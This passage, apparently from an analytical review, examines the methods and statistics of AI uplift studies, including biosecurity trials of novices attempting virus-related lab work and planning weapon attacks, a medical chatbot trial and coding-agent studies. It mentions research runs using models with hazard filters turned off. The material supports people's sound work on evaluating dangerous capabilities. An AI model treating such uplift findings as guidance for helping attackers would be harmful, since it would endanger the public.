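McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers sometimes define the control condition as "2023 level online resources" to exclude the influence of AI. This is hard to arrange because search engines now include AI and people use it to write material for the web, so even participants who follow every rule can read AI-written answers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest barring the control group from certain search engines or websites, or finding other workarounds. But if researchers block too much, the control group will have a worse internet than ordinary people do, and the AI will seem more useful than it is.

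Control participants in an uplift study can also break the rules by asking a commercial chatbot in the evening and bringing the answer back the next day. Control patients in a drug trial usually can't do the equivalent, because they can't buy the experimental drug. Participants may also hear answers from someone in the treatment arm, which is more likely if the researchers recruit everyone from one organisation or if the participants work in the same building.

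Incentives make the problem harder. Many scenarios of deliberate harm involve someone determined and persistent, so participants on a flat fee may give up much sooner than the people they represent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest hourly pay suited to participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. They acknowledge that a bonus also gives people a reason to cheat. Control participants are especially tempted if they believe a chatbot would get them to the next milestone. Some violations are due to carelessness or unclear instructions.

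In a wet lab, participants who share equipment may also affect one another's results. One person's mistake can spoil the samples of someone who uses the equipment later, whichever arm each of them is in. Their results are then not independent, so the study provides less information than it would with the same number of independent results. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to monitor compliance, for example by providing devices with monitoring tools, and to report their precautions and any notable breaches.

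Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, and 30% of the control arm secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control arm's success rate becomes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. The study will show a difference of 7 percentage points instead of 10, and a risk ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2. When the task is hazardous, underestimating how much the AI helps is more dangerous than overestimating it. Researchers can adjust for this contamination if they know how many people in each arm used AI, but participants who broke the rules may not admit it.

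Outside a controlled setting, the difference in AI use between the treatment and control arms can be small. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial with social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. The company gave 400 of them two months of access to its agent, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. In the treatment arm, 34% used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% in the control arm. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for checking whether results held up under different assumptions.

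Those given access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. AI may still affect the number of papers, because the share of people using it on these three tasks differed between the groups by only 7 to 11 percentage points. Suppose that cleaning data with AI made a person 20 percentage points more likely to finish a paper. If access helped in no other way, a 9-point difference in use would raise the share of people with a finished paper by only 1.8 points (0.09 × 20), which few trials could detect. The result is more useful as an estimate of what happens when a company gives away an agent in a profession where AI is already spreading.

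People may also refuse to join a control arm. METR (2026) reports this in a study of experienced software developers that began in August 2025. The 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to a condition that allowed or prohibited AI. Some potential participants declined because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was prohibited.

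The study was therefore missing many of the developers and tasks for which AI was likely to help most. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Random assignment could not solve this problem, because the selection happened before it. Developers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

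Novices may find it easier to give up AI for a few days, because the task is not part of their normal work. But people who already rely on chatbots for everyday questions may avoid a study that could bar them from using AI, and those who do join may resent being in the control arm and try less hard.

### Writing a plan and revising one

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) separates two kinds of help that a simple comparison would mix. Generative uplift is help with making a plan from nothing, and revisionist uplift is help with improving a plan that someone already has. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model on written plans for causing serious harm in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Nobody carried out any of the plans.

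| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Writes a plan with internet search but no model | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Writes a plan with internet search but no model | Does not take part |
| Treatment only | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

The researchers estimated generative uplift by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who had worked without the model on day 1. They estimated revisionist uplift by comparing the crossover group's plans on day 2 with the same people's plans on day 1. The crossover group was used in both comparisons, so they needed to recruit fewer people.

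Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. They report 527 final participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. Each group had between 35 and 49 people in each domain. In three of the domains, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum. The researchers say they balanced the groups by experience with language models but do not mention assigning people at random. If assignment was not random, the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

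The grading was more careful than in many similar studies. At least two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate scored each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. They rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. If their scores differed by 3 or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on a probability, another expert also scored the plan. Blinding the graders protects against bias from any who expect AI to help, though a grader might still recognise a model's writing style.

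The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it appeared in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. In each, at least one measure had to improve by at least a tenth of the scale, and that improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. Only the radiological domain met this standard, out of the radiological, chemical, biological and nuclear domains. In the chemical domain, the model helped with revising the operational side of plans but not with the science. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, a repeat test found no results above the study's thresholds.

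Experts rated the model's instructions at or above expert level in 69% of the chemical plans made with it and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological domain met the rule for uplift. Expert ratings alone would therefore have given a different impression, which is a good reason to keep a control group. The model may still have helped where this demanding rule was not met, especially since each group had fewer than 50 people. An earlier RAND study, which Gupta and colleagues cite, had only 15 teams and found no significant difference between planning with the internet alone and planning with a language model as well. A sample that small would miss all but a very large effect.

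The generative comparison is the more trustworthy half of the Amazon study because both sides had one day. The revisionist comparison has a serious weakness, because people often improve their work when they come back to it. By day 2, members of the crossover group had slept on their plans, had more time and knew what the task required, so some might have fixed their mistakes without any help. No group worked for a second day without the model, so the study can't separate the model's effect from that of the extra day.

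Suppose that plans score an average of 4.0 out of 10 on day 1 and 5.5 after a second day with the model. If similar people would have reached 5.0 after a second day without the model, it added only 0.5 of the 1.5-point rise. A statistical test could confirm that the rise was not due to chance, but it would not identify the cause.

The before-and-after comparison is still useful when it shows little or no improvement. If a second day normally helps, then little improvement after a second day with the model suggests that the model contributed little. This conclusion is not certain, because people might also get tired or bored. Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one domain the generative and revisionist comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, which they take as evidence that making and revising a plan are different abilities. They may be right, but the two comparisons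 also differ in how long people worked, and one compares different people while the other compares the same people before and after. Because the rule requires both comparisons to pass, an extra day alone could not have produced the radiological result.

### Comparing two models on one task

In February, METR listed alternatives to its developer study, including giving everyone the same task so that participants could no longer choose which tasks to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot of this idea. The pilot also dropped the arm without AI and instead randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. The pilot tested uplift for people doing AI research, not for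 novices.

Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which gives the published speed-up of about 1.8 (8 divided by 4.4). The hours count active human work, so the ratio does not measure computing time or cost. It also does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Combining it with an estimate from another study would repeat the mistake of subtracting one tutoring result from another.

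How much a 1.8-fold speed-up matters also depends on how quickly progress slows down. Suppose the script initially takes 100 minutes to run, and people with Opus 4.6 cut this to 42 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 40 minutes after eight. If people with Fable 5 reach 40 minutes after 4.4 hours, the speed-up is 1.8, but their scripts are only two minutes faster than the other group's at that point. If progress with Opus 4.6 were steady instead, that group's scripts would still take 67 minutes after 4.4 hours. The speed-up would again be 1.8, but the gap would be 27 minutes.

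METR describes its research notes as unpolished updates with less review than its other research. A single task can also favour one model for reasons that have little to do with research in general, such as familiarity with a particular programming library. The pilot is stronger evidence that the method is workable than that Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as fast.

The method would be harder to use with novices, because researchers can calculate a speed-up only if both groups reach the same standard. In the 2025 laboratory trial, only about 5% to 7% of each group completed the full workflow. If one group never reaches the standard, researchers don't know how long it would take and can't calculate the speed-up.

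## Scoring the finished result and the steps towards it

Only nine of the 153 participants in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the core of the procedure. If the researchers had recorded only this, the other 144 would all have counted as the same failure, whether they had never started or had gone wrong at the end. The choice of outcome therefore affects both how much a study can detect and what its result means.

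The easiest outcome to score is an answer to a test question, like the multiple-choice answers that Zhang and colleagues collected for most of their task sets. A written plan is harder to score because experts have to read it and estimate whether it would work. Someone who can describe a procedure may also be unable to carry it out. A physical result, such as a dish of living cells, reflects manual skill too, and an instrument can often measure it. But producing one takes a laboratory and weeks of work, so few studies have tried it.

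### The planning studies of 2024

The best-known early studies scored written plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale. Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational ratings (the square root of their product), because a failure in either area would ruin the plan. A plan with ratings of 9 and 1 would score 3, below their ordinary average of 5.

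Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points that could easily be chance (P = 0.64). Calculated from the published team scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Scores among the AI teams ranged from about 2 to 5, so who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. One of the two models refused to answer many questions, so its users went back to ordinary searching.

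OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants completed five written tasks in a session of up to five hours, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10. Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. The biologists used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may have come from the model rather than their expertise.

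Neither gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, although OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. People who missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same category, because in practice the early mistake would have stopped them. Answers written with AI also scored higher for completeness, but OpenAI suspects this was partly because models write down more detail, whereas people searching the web don't always record everything they find.

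Walsh (2024) warned that neither study was conclusive. Both tested models from 2023, and neither asked anyone to do physical work. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that newer models could already guide motivated users. The null results of 2024 are now mainly of historical interest.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

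In the 2025 trial reported by Hong and colleagues, the research non-profit Active Site scored physical results. The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and offered each participant 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks. People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could not join. Before the random assignment, everyone took the same four-hour lesson in using language models, which contained no examples from the study.

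People in the control arm could use search engines, videos, scientific databases and online textbooks. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them or ask for help by email or messaging. The treatment arm had the same resources plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block hazardous requests turned off. The arms worked in separate spaces, and no one was allowed to study the tasks at home.

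The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA. Together the tasks model the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and chose tasks that did not together form a dangerous procedure.

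Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and no training on the equipment beyond safety. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once. The trial therefore tested whether novices could find a workable method as well as follow one.

The participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Everyone submitted samples under a code, and two coordinators who took no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before testing. Laboratory instruments then measured most of the results against fixed standards. This protects against bias better than blind marking of written plans, where a grader may recognise a model's prose.

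### How many people finished

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the control rate. The low completion rate surprised many forecasters, whose median prediction for the AI arm was 27%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

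| Task | Succeeded without AI | Succeeded with AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

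A single extra success in the AI arm would have made the two completion rates almost identical. The main outcome also depended heavily on cloning, the only task on which the AI arm did worse. Of the 14 people in the AI arm who succeeded at virus production, only four completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the nine in the control arm. A model that helps with two parts of a procedure adds little to the completion rate if most people get stuck on another part.

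Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit, but the difference was significant only among people who attended regularly. Of these, 79.7% succeeded in the AI arm and 62.5% in the control arm (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing four tasks separately because they reasoned that each involves a distinct skill. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 here, and the regular attenders' result would not have been significant at that threshold.

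By one measure, the AI arm also succeeded at cell culture six days sooner (95% interval 1 to 11 days), averaging 33.3 days compared with 39.3 without AI. This measure counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole window of about 53 days, so part of the difference comes from more people succeeding with AI. Because people worked on several tasks in parallel, the researchers treat the figure as a rough guide to overall efficiency. The median number of attempts needed to succeed was three with AI and four without it.

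The trial found no significant difference in time to completion for the other tasks or for the core tasks combined, but so few people finished that it had little chance of detecting one.

### Milestones and smaller steps

Before the trial, the researchers also set a milestone for each task, a lower standard that would show substantial progress. In cell culture, the milestone was one healthy generation of cells, while success required three in a row. A larger share of people reached the milestone with AI than without it in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%). In virus production, both rates were about 13%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

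The virus production milestone was flawed. In the AI arm, ten people reached it but 14 succeeded at the task, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The milestone and the final test measured different properties of the samples. Equal milestone rates on this task are therefore poor evidence that the two arms made equal progress.

Milestones also came late in each task, so they could not separate people who had made a decent start from people who had done nothing. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. Early steps included reporting a start and requesting materials, and the last step in each task was success. The AI arm had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of cloning. Active Site's summary for general readers gives the count as 16 of 17, with the same exception.

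A score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has normally passed the first four, so an arm in which more people start will tend to stay ahead. The same 153 people also did all four tasks, so a few unusually able people in one arm could raise its figures throughout. Four of the 22 steps were measured only by participants' own reports that they had begun.

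### Turning partial progress into one number

To avoid counting each step as a new piece of evidence, the researchers used an ordinal model. Ordinal data have an order but no fixed distances, so step 4 is further than step 2 without being twice as far. In this trial, each participant gets one score per task, which is the furthest step they reached. For every step k, the model assumes that

log(odds of reaching at least step k) = aₖ + b × AI

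where AI is 1 for someone in the treatment arm and 0 for someone in the control arm. Each step has its own value of a, which falls as the steps get harder to reach. The value of b is the same for all the steps in a task, and raising the number e to the power b gives the odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means that people with AI tended to get further.

Suppose the odds ratio is 1.5. The model would then predict the following for an invented task.

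| Progress | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least started | 80% | 86% |
| At least halfway | 50% | 60% |
| Finished | 10% | 14% |

With about 75 people in each arm, a pass-or-fail score would rest on roughly 8 successes in one arm and 11 in the other, far too few to tell whether AI helped or the difference was due to chance. The ordinal model also uses the larger numbers of people who started or got halfway. This makes it more sensitive, but it relies on the assumption that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step.

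For the real tasks, the model produced posterior probabilities. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before the data are collected, and updates it with the results to get the posterior. The researchers used weak priors that mainly discouraged extreme values. The posterior probability that AI helped people progress further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. With weak priors, 81% is roughly equivalent to a one-sided P-value of 0.19, which few readers would find impressive by itself. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence. These probabilities don't measure how large the benefit was.

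The assumption of a constant odds ratio looks doubtful for cloning. The published counts give an odds ratio of about 1.3 at the milestone and 0.8 at the finish. Chance could explain the change, because few people finished. But if AI helped more at the beginning than at the end, a single odds ratio would mostly describe the beginning, where there were more successes. The model could then estimate a benefit from AI even if AI didn't help more people finish.

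### How the pooled estimate works

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, including the warm-up. This analysis ignored the smaller steps and used only success or failure on each task. The researchers fitted a model of this form:

log(odds that a participant succeeds at a task) = task difficulty + AI effect on that task × AI + participant's skill

The skill term is needed because a person's results on different tasks are related. Someone careful at cell culture will probably be careful at other tasks too.

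The model lets the AI effect vary between the five tasks but treats the effects as related, a method called partial pooling. It pulls each task's estimate towards the average, most strongly where there is least information, so a ratio based on 12 successes against 14 moves more than one based on 53 against 42. Separate estimates would be very uncertain for the rarer outcomes, and a single shared effect would ignore real differences between tasks.

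For completing all three core tasks, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 and a 78% probability of any benefit. The 95% credible interval is 0.69 to 2.35, which means the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model and its prior are right. The observed ratio was 0.79, so pooling moved the estimate from slight harm to slight help. This was possible because the observed ratio was based on nine people and the model also used the other results, most of which favoured AI. Active Site's summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the average novice's uplift, which matches this model's interval rather than the much wider one from the direct comparison.

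The better-known figure of about 1.4 is an estimate of the AI's effect on one typical task, so it should not be quoted as the effect on finishing the whole procedure. The researchers used the model to simulate new people attempting a new task of the same general kind, with its difficulty and AI effect drawn from the range that the five real tasks suggested. Across many simulations, the risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The upper limit happens to match that of the observed main result, but the two come from separate calculations.

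The researchers compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Adding individual skill made the predictions much better, while partial pooling made almost no difference. All four versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates, although they disagreed more about single tasks. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the main weakness remains that five tasks are very few for estimating how much AI's effect varies. If cloning is typical of the hardest laboratory work, the estimate for a typical task probably overstates how much AI helps.

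### Which analyses came first

Researchers who see the data before choosing an analysis can unintentionally pick the one that gives the most interesting answer. Hong and colleagues registered the trial's main outcome and the milestones before participants began. They registered a detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, but before they knew which results belonged to which arm. The plan covered success on each task, time to success and most subgroup comparisons. It also replaced the original statistical test with one better suited to small numbers.

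The researchers added the pooled estimate afterwards, in response to the low completion rates. The step-by-step model does not appear among the planned outcomes either, and the researchers call their findings about progress exploratory. Both analyses still have some value, but the result the researchers had committed to in advance showed no benefit from AI, and the most favourable results came from the parts of the study where they had the most freedom to choose their methods.

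The researchers also changed some standards. On the second day, so few participants were passing the warm-up that the researchers let anyone who met an easier standard move on. Later they let people move on after ten days even without meeting it. After the trial, they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to make the higher amount realistic. They still did not know who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour AI. The change affected how many people counted as having finished, though, and a stricter standard might have given a different ratio.

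### Does progress lead to a finished procedure?

One reason to score steps, Active Site points out, is that differences are easier to detect when success rates are nearer 50%. If AI doubled the odds of success, a control rate of 6.6% would rise to about 12%, a difference of four or five people in an arm of this size. A control rate of 50% would rise to 67%, a difference of about 13 people.

Scoring the steps also has a practical justification, because the eight-week limit is arbitrary and a real user could keep going. Someone who has found a method, chosen the right materials and produced a first usable sample is probably closer to finishing than someone who never began. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for METR (2026) that AI showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on end-to-end success. If the early steps are what discourage most beginners,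 help with them could matter a good deal over a longer period.

The opposing argument is that participants can sometimes pass early steps easily without learning anything useful. In cloning, participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Participants pass three of the 22 steps, one each in cloning, virus production and RNA measurement, by submitting any request, correct or not, so a model that confidently recommends the wrong materials could improve scores on those steps.

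The published counts show what happened after the milestone in three of the tasks. The exception is virus production, where people could succeed without reaching the milestone.

| Task | Without AI: reached milestone, then finished | With AI: reached milestone, then finished |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49, then 42 (86%) | 58, then 53 (91%) |
| Molecular cloning | 18, then 14 (78%) | 22, then 12 (55%) |
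| RNA measurement | 7, then 5 (71%) | 14, then 8 (57%) |

In cell culture, the AI arm's lead at the milestone lasted to the end. In cloning, the AI arm had four more people reach the milestone but two fewer finish. In RNA measurement, its lead shrank from seven people at the milestone to three at the end. AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, after which they struggled, and chance could easily produce differences of this size, so these results don't show that AI made the last stage harder. But the cloning result is a good reason not to convert extra progress into an expected number of extra completions.

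Both interpretations fit the data. Treating the step results as a success that the main outcome missed would be misleading, because the main outcome is what the trial set out to measure.

 The steps are better evidence that AI helped novices to get started and to get further than that it helped them to finish.

Results for single tasks need particular care because the tasks affected one another. Participants chose which tasks to work on and had to keep cells alive before they could attempt virus production. The tasks also opened at different times, with RNA measurement available only from the 23rd session. Hong and colleagues warn that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI on a task from the effects of the task's difficulty, timing and prerequisites, and of participants' choices.

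For example, the higher success rate in virus production may have come partly from AI's help with cell culture, which would have let more people attempt production. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the full arms fair, so the rates of 18% and 12% give a reasonable estimate of the overall effect of access to AI under these rules, but they don't show which steps AI helped with. The step scores have the same problem, since someone who spent the final weeks on cloning and never tried RNA measurement gets the lowest score for RNA, however capable they were.

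Even the nine people who completed all three core tasks did not carry out the whole workflow. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and set the tasks separately rather than as one continuous procedure.

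## What happens between the novice and the model

An AI system can help with a practical task only through the person using it. The novice has to ask a suitable question and supply the relevant facts, the model has to give a good answer, the novice has to recognise that the answer is good, and the novice then has to carry it out. Failure at any of these four steps can leave a trial with no benefit to report. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

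If a study finds that a model gave novices little help, how long that finding holds depends on which step failed. Developers may correct a model's wrong answers in its next version. But if novices can't tell good answers from bad ones, or lack the manual skill to carry out the instructions, a better model may make much less difference.

Elicitation means getting a model to produce the useful output it is capable of. When researchers test a model alone, they do this themselves, usually by putting the whole problem into the prompt. In an uplift study, the novices do it, and they may not know which facts matter. In a few trials, researchers have reviewed the conversations to find out where novices failed to get or use the model's help.

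### Medical questions from the public

The clearest example comes from medicine rather than laboratory work. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had fallen ill. Each participant was given one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered.

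Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control arm, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions, which allows a comparison at three points.

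| At least one relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Much of the loss between the first two rows seems to come from what participants typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

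Participants' poor judgement explains at least part of the drop between the second and third rows. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. The scoring also accounts for some of the drop, because one relevant condition was enough to count as a success and a shorter list is less likely to contain one.

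The control group was better than the AI users at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If the AI users succeeded 34.5% of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 48% of the time. None of the AI groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action, and about 43% of all answers to that question were correct. The models alone were correct only 56.3% of the time on that question, so there was less correct advice that could be lost between the model and the user.

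Predicting such failures without recruiting anyone would be much cheaper, and Bean and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. They first tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. They then replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. Their scores on the course of action only weakly predicted the human scores.

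The study is a poor guide to how well current chatbots give medical advice, because the conversations took place between August and October 2024. The participants also earned only £2.25 each and were not ill, so they may have asked fewer questions than a worried patient would. The study is much better evidence that a model's score when tested alone can be a very bad predictor of how well people do with its help. Medical training may not remove this problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians diagnosed only slightly better with a language model. In both, the AI alone did better than the professionals using it.

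### Biology questions with more time

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had several models and far more time. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer computer tasks. They usually did one task each, and had up to 13 hours for the most demanding ones. In the treatment condition, participants could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as a Google tool that searches the web and writes a research report.

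Here the AI helped novices a great deal. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On one programming task, the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The exception was the molecular biology test, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

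The effect is large, but the paper's headline figure of 4.16 makes it look larger because it is an odds ratio. Multiplying the 5% base rate by 4.16 would give an accuracy of about 21% with AI, but the adjusted figure was just over 17%, or about 3.4 times the base rate. The rise of 12 percentage points is easier to interpret, and it still left novices with AI getting more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

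#### Why the models often did better alone

As on the molecular biology test, the models alone scored higher (60.5%) than the novices using them (42.2%) on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. Inexperience with AI does not fully explain the gap, because some participants had worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation either. According to the researchers' analysis of participants' written responses, 83.1% of the novices with AI tried to verify the models' output, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who sees two models disagree may have no good way to choose between them. Checking helps only if the novice can recognise a mistake. Otherwise, it can lead them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred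 more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation. This is a correlation, though, and deferring helps only when the model is usually right.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Novices who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without it. AI therefore made confidence a slightly better guide, but it also made participants more confident.

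Participants were also poor judges of how the AI helped them. They most often named explaining concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as its most useful contribution, and only 12% named detecting errors. But the researchers estimate that AI made responses 37 percentage points more likely to include the correction of a major error, while it had no significant effect on how often participants explained things or did research independently. The 37-point estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 67 points, and it relies on language models to classify the responses.

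The assisted novices beat the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, but they may not have done so by adding something of their own. A few participants found that questions from this test were posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason. The participants could also search the web and compare several models, whereas the researchers put each question to one model at a time. A single model with the same tools and as many attempts might have scored higher too, so a model-alone score isn't necessarily the most a model can do.

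#### What critics say about the study

One objection in *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI models, is that the novices remained incompetent in absolute terms. They did get most answers wrong, but the marking was strict. On three of the tests, participants had to select all the correct statements in a list and no others, and even experts scored only between 22% and 33%. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the novices with AI were still ahead on all three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the results may not show that the novices had overtaken them.

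The post also objects that only one of the eight task sets, a long virology design exercise, was truly sensitive, and that AI made no clear difference on it. The first claim is too strong, since the virology and pathogen tests also cover knowledge that could be used for harm, and AI helped considerably on both. The second is correct, but the exercise was a poor test of AI. The researchers gave every human participant the key scientific paper, so those without AI already had the most useful source. They also accidentally left out a required part of the human participants' instructions. These problems could easily explain the lack of a clear difference.

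Another complaint is that the study gave people several models without testing whether having a choice mattered. The platform recorded every model call, and the analysis covers how people compared answers. But no group had just one model, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from that choice.

A more serious weakness is that only ten people took the written tests, and another ten might have been much better or worse at using the models. The participants also knew whether they had AI, and those without it may have tried less hard. These problems make the exact multiple doubtful, however one calculates it, but they don't make it likely that the whole effect is spurious, given its size on the virology and pathogen tests.

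Zhang and colleagues accept the objection that everything took place on a computer. They say it is an open question how their findings would carry over to a physical laboratory.

### Wrong choices before the bench work

In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not significantly raise the completion rate. Novices had access to models with the necessary knowledge, so the obstacle appeared to be their lack of skill at the bench. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what they found about one step of the cloning task.

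In this step, participants had to choose suitable materials from a list and a suitable method for using them. They could do this at a computer, and it required no manual skill. The researchers picked the step because later success depended on it, a model with enough context should have been able to get it right, and the notebooks made the outcome easy to check.

Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, and 12 people went on to succeed. On those figures, almost everyone who requested materials passed the intellectual part, but only 21% of those who passed it (12 of 56) then managed the physical part.

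But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right, so a participant could order the right materials and not use them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded the step by what each person used in their last attempt. By this measure, 27 people had used a wrong combination of materials, including the four whom the original analysis had counted as wrong. Another four had the right materials but used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

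| | Original coding | Recoded by what people used |
|---|---|---|
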